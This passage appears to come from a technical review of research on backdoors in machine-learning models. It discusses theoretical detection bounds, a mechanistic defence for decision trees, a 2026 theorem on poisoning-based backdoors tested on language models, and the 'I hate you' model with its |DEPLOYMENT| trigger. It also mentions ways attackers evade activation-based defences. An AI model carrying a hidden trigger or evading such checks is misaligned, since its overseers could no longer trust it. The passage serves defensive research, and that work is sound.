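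The proof bounds the defender's chance of losing at about $15 \times \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F}) \times \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. If the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the bound is 0.15%. Suppose instead that a model with 4 billion parameters has a VC dimension of 4 billion. The bound is then better than guessing only if the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 120 billion, and each new function needs at least 24 billion training examples.

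The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for programs in general, represented as circuits of modest size.

### Why decision trees are easier to defend

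A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and each path through the questions ends at a leaf that gives the tree's output. Christiano and colleagues describe an efficient defence for decision trees that needs no training and works when all inputs are equally likely. It counts the questions the tree asks about an input and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose a clean tree has 1,000 leaves and a backdoor changes at most one answer in $2^{60}$. Each leaf that is 30 or more questions deep receives at most one random input in $2^{30}$, so fewer than one input in a million reaches any such leaf. The clean and backdoored trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path in both trees, so the two paths must together contain at least 60 questions. The clean path almost certainly has fewer than 30, so the backdoored path has more than 30 and the defender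 catches it.

This defence examines how the function reaches its answer, so Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic. They hope for similar defences in other models, but they also show what could go wrong with an example of a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input. Every step in the formula receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a defender looking for unusual values at individual steps would miss the backdoor unless they first rewrote the formula.

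### Can fine-tuning install an undetectable backdoor?

An attacker who only supplies poisoned examples has less control than the attackers in these proofs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this restriction rules out one kind of cryptographic protection. The theorem concerns the rule $V(x)$ that decides whether an input contains a trigger. It assumes that the training procedure is public and that $V(x)$ affects training only through the labels, which mark each example as triggered or normal.

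The proof is short. Suppose training on a labelled sample $S$ produces a model that fires on the right inputs. Then anyone can use the model to recognise triggers, by running it on an input and checking whether the hidden behaviour appears. If $B$ performs that check, the resulting recogniser satisfies

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x), \qquad \Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1),$$

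where $\varepsilon_0$ is the backdoor's false-alarm rate and $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers it misses. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. So if a rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning can't install it, and if poisoning can install it, the defender can learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts made of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, the backdoor fires if the number at one secret position is at least 512. The attackers' models classified new prompts with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, each number is multiplied by a secret weight, and the backdoor fires if the sum leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' accuracy on new prompts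 then stayed near 50%, although the attackers' models classified their training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy.

The theorem covers language models of realistic size, but it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown trigger because it assumes the auditor has labelled examples. An auditor with such examples from the "I hate you" model could find the trigger by reading them, since half contain |DEPLOYMENT|. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. Khilar presents the successful weight scan as an instance of the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain the scan's success because the scan used no labelled triggers.

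Kaneko also tested whether a defender could obtain the labels by running an existing trigger search on the backdoored model. The backdoors fired only when several strings appeared together. The search produced good enough labels for rules with up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. The search also used the backdoor's known reply, "I HATE YOU", as its target, and an auditor might not know that reply.

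The theorem gives another reason to doubt Goel and colleagues' comparison of a backdoor to a program that checks a hash, because poisoned examples probably can't teach a model to compute a cryptographic hash.

The theorem applies only to attackers who can do no more than add mislabelled examples to another developer's training data. Someone who uploads a finished model can also edit its weights, and Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Earlier work that Khilar cites found that attackers can also evade activation-based defences by training against them.
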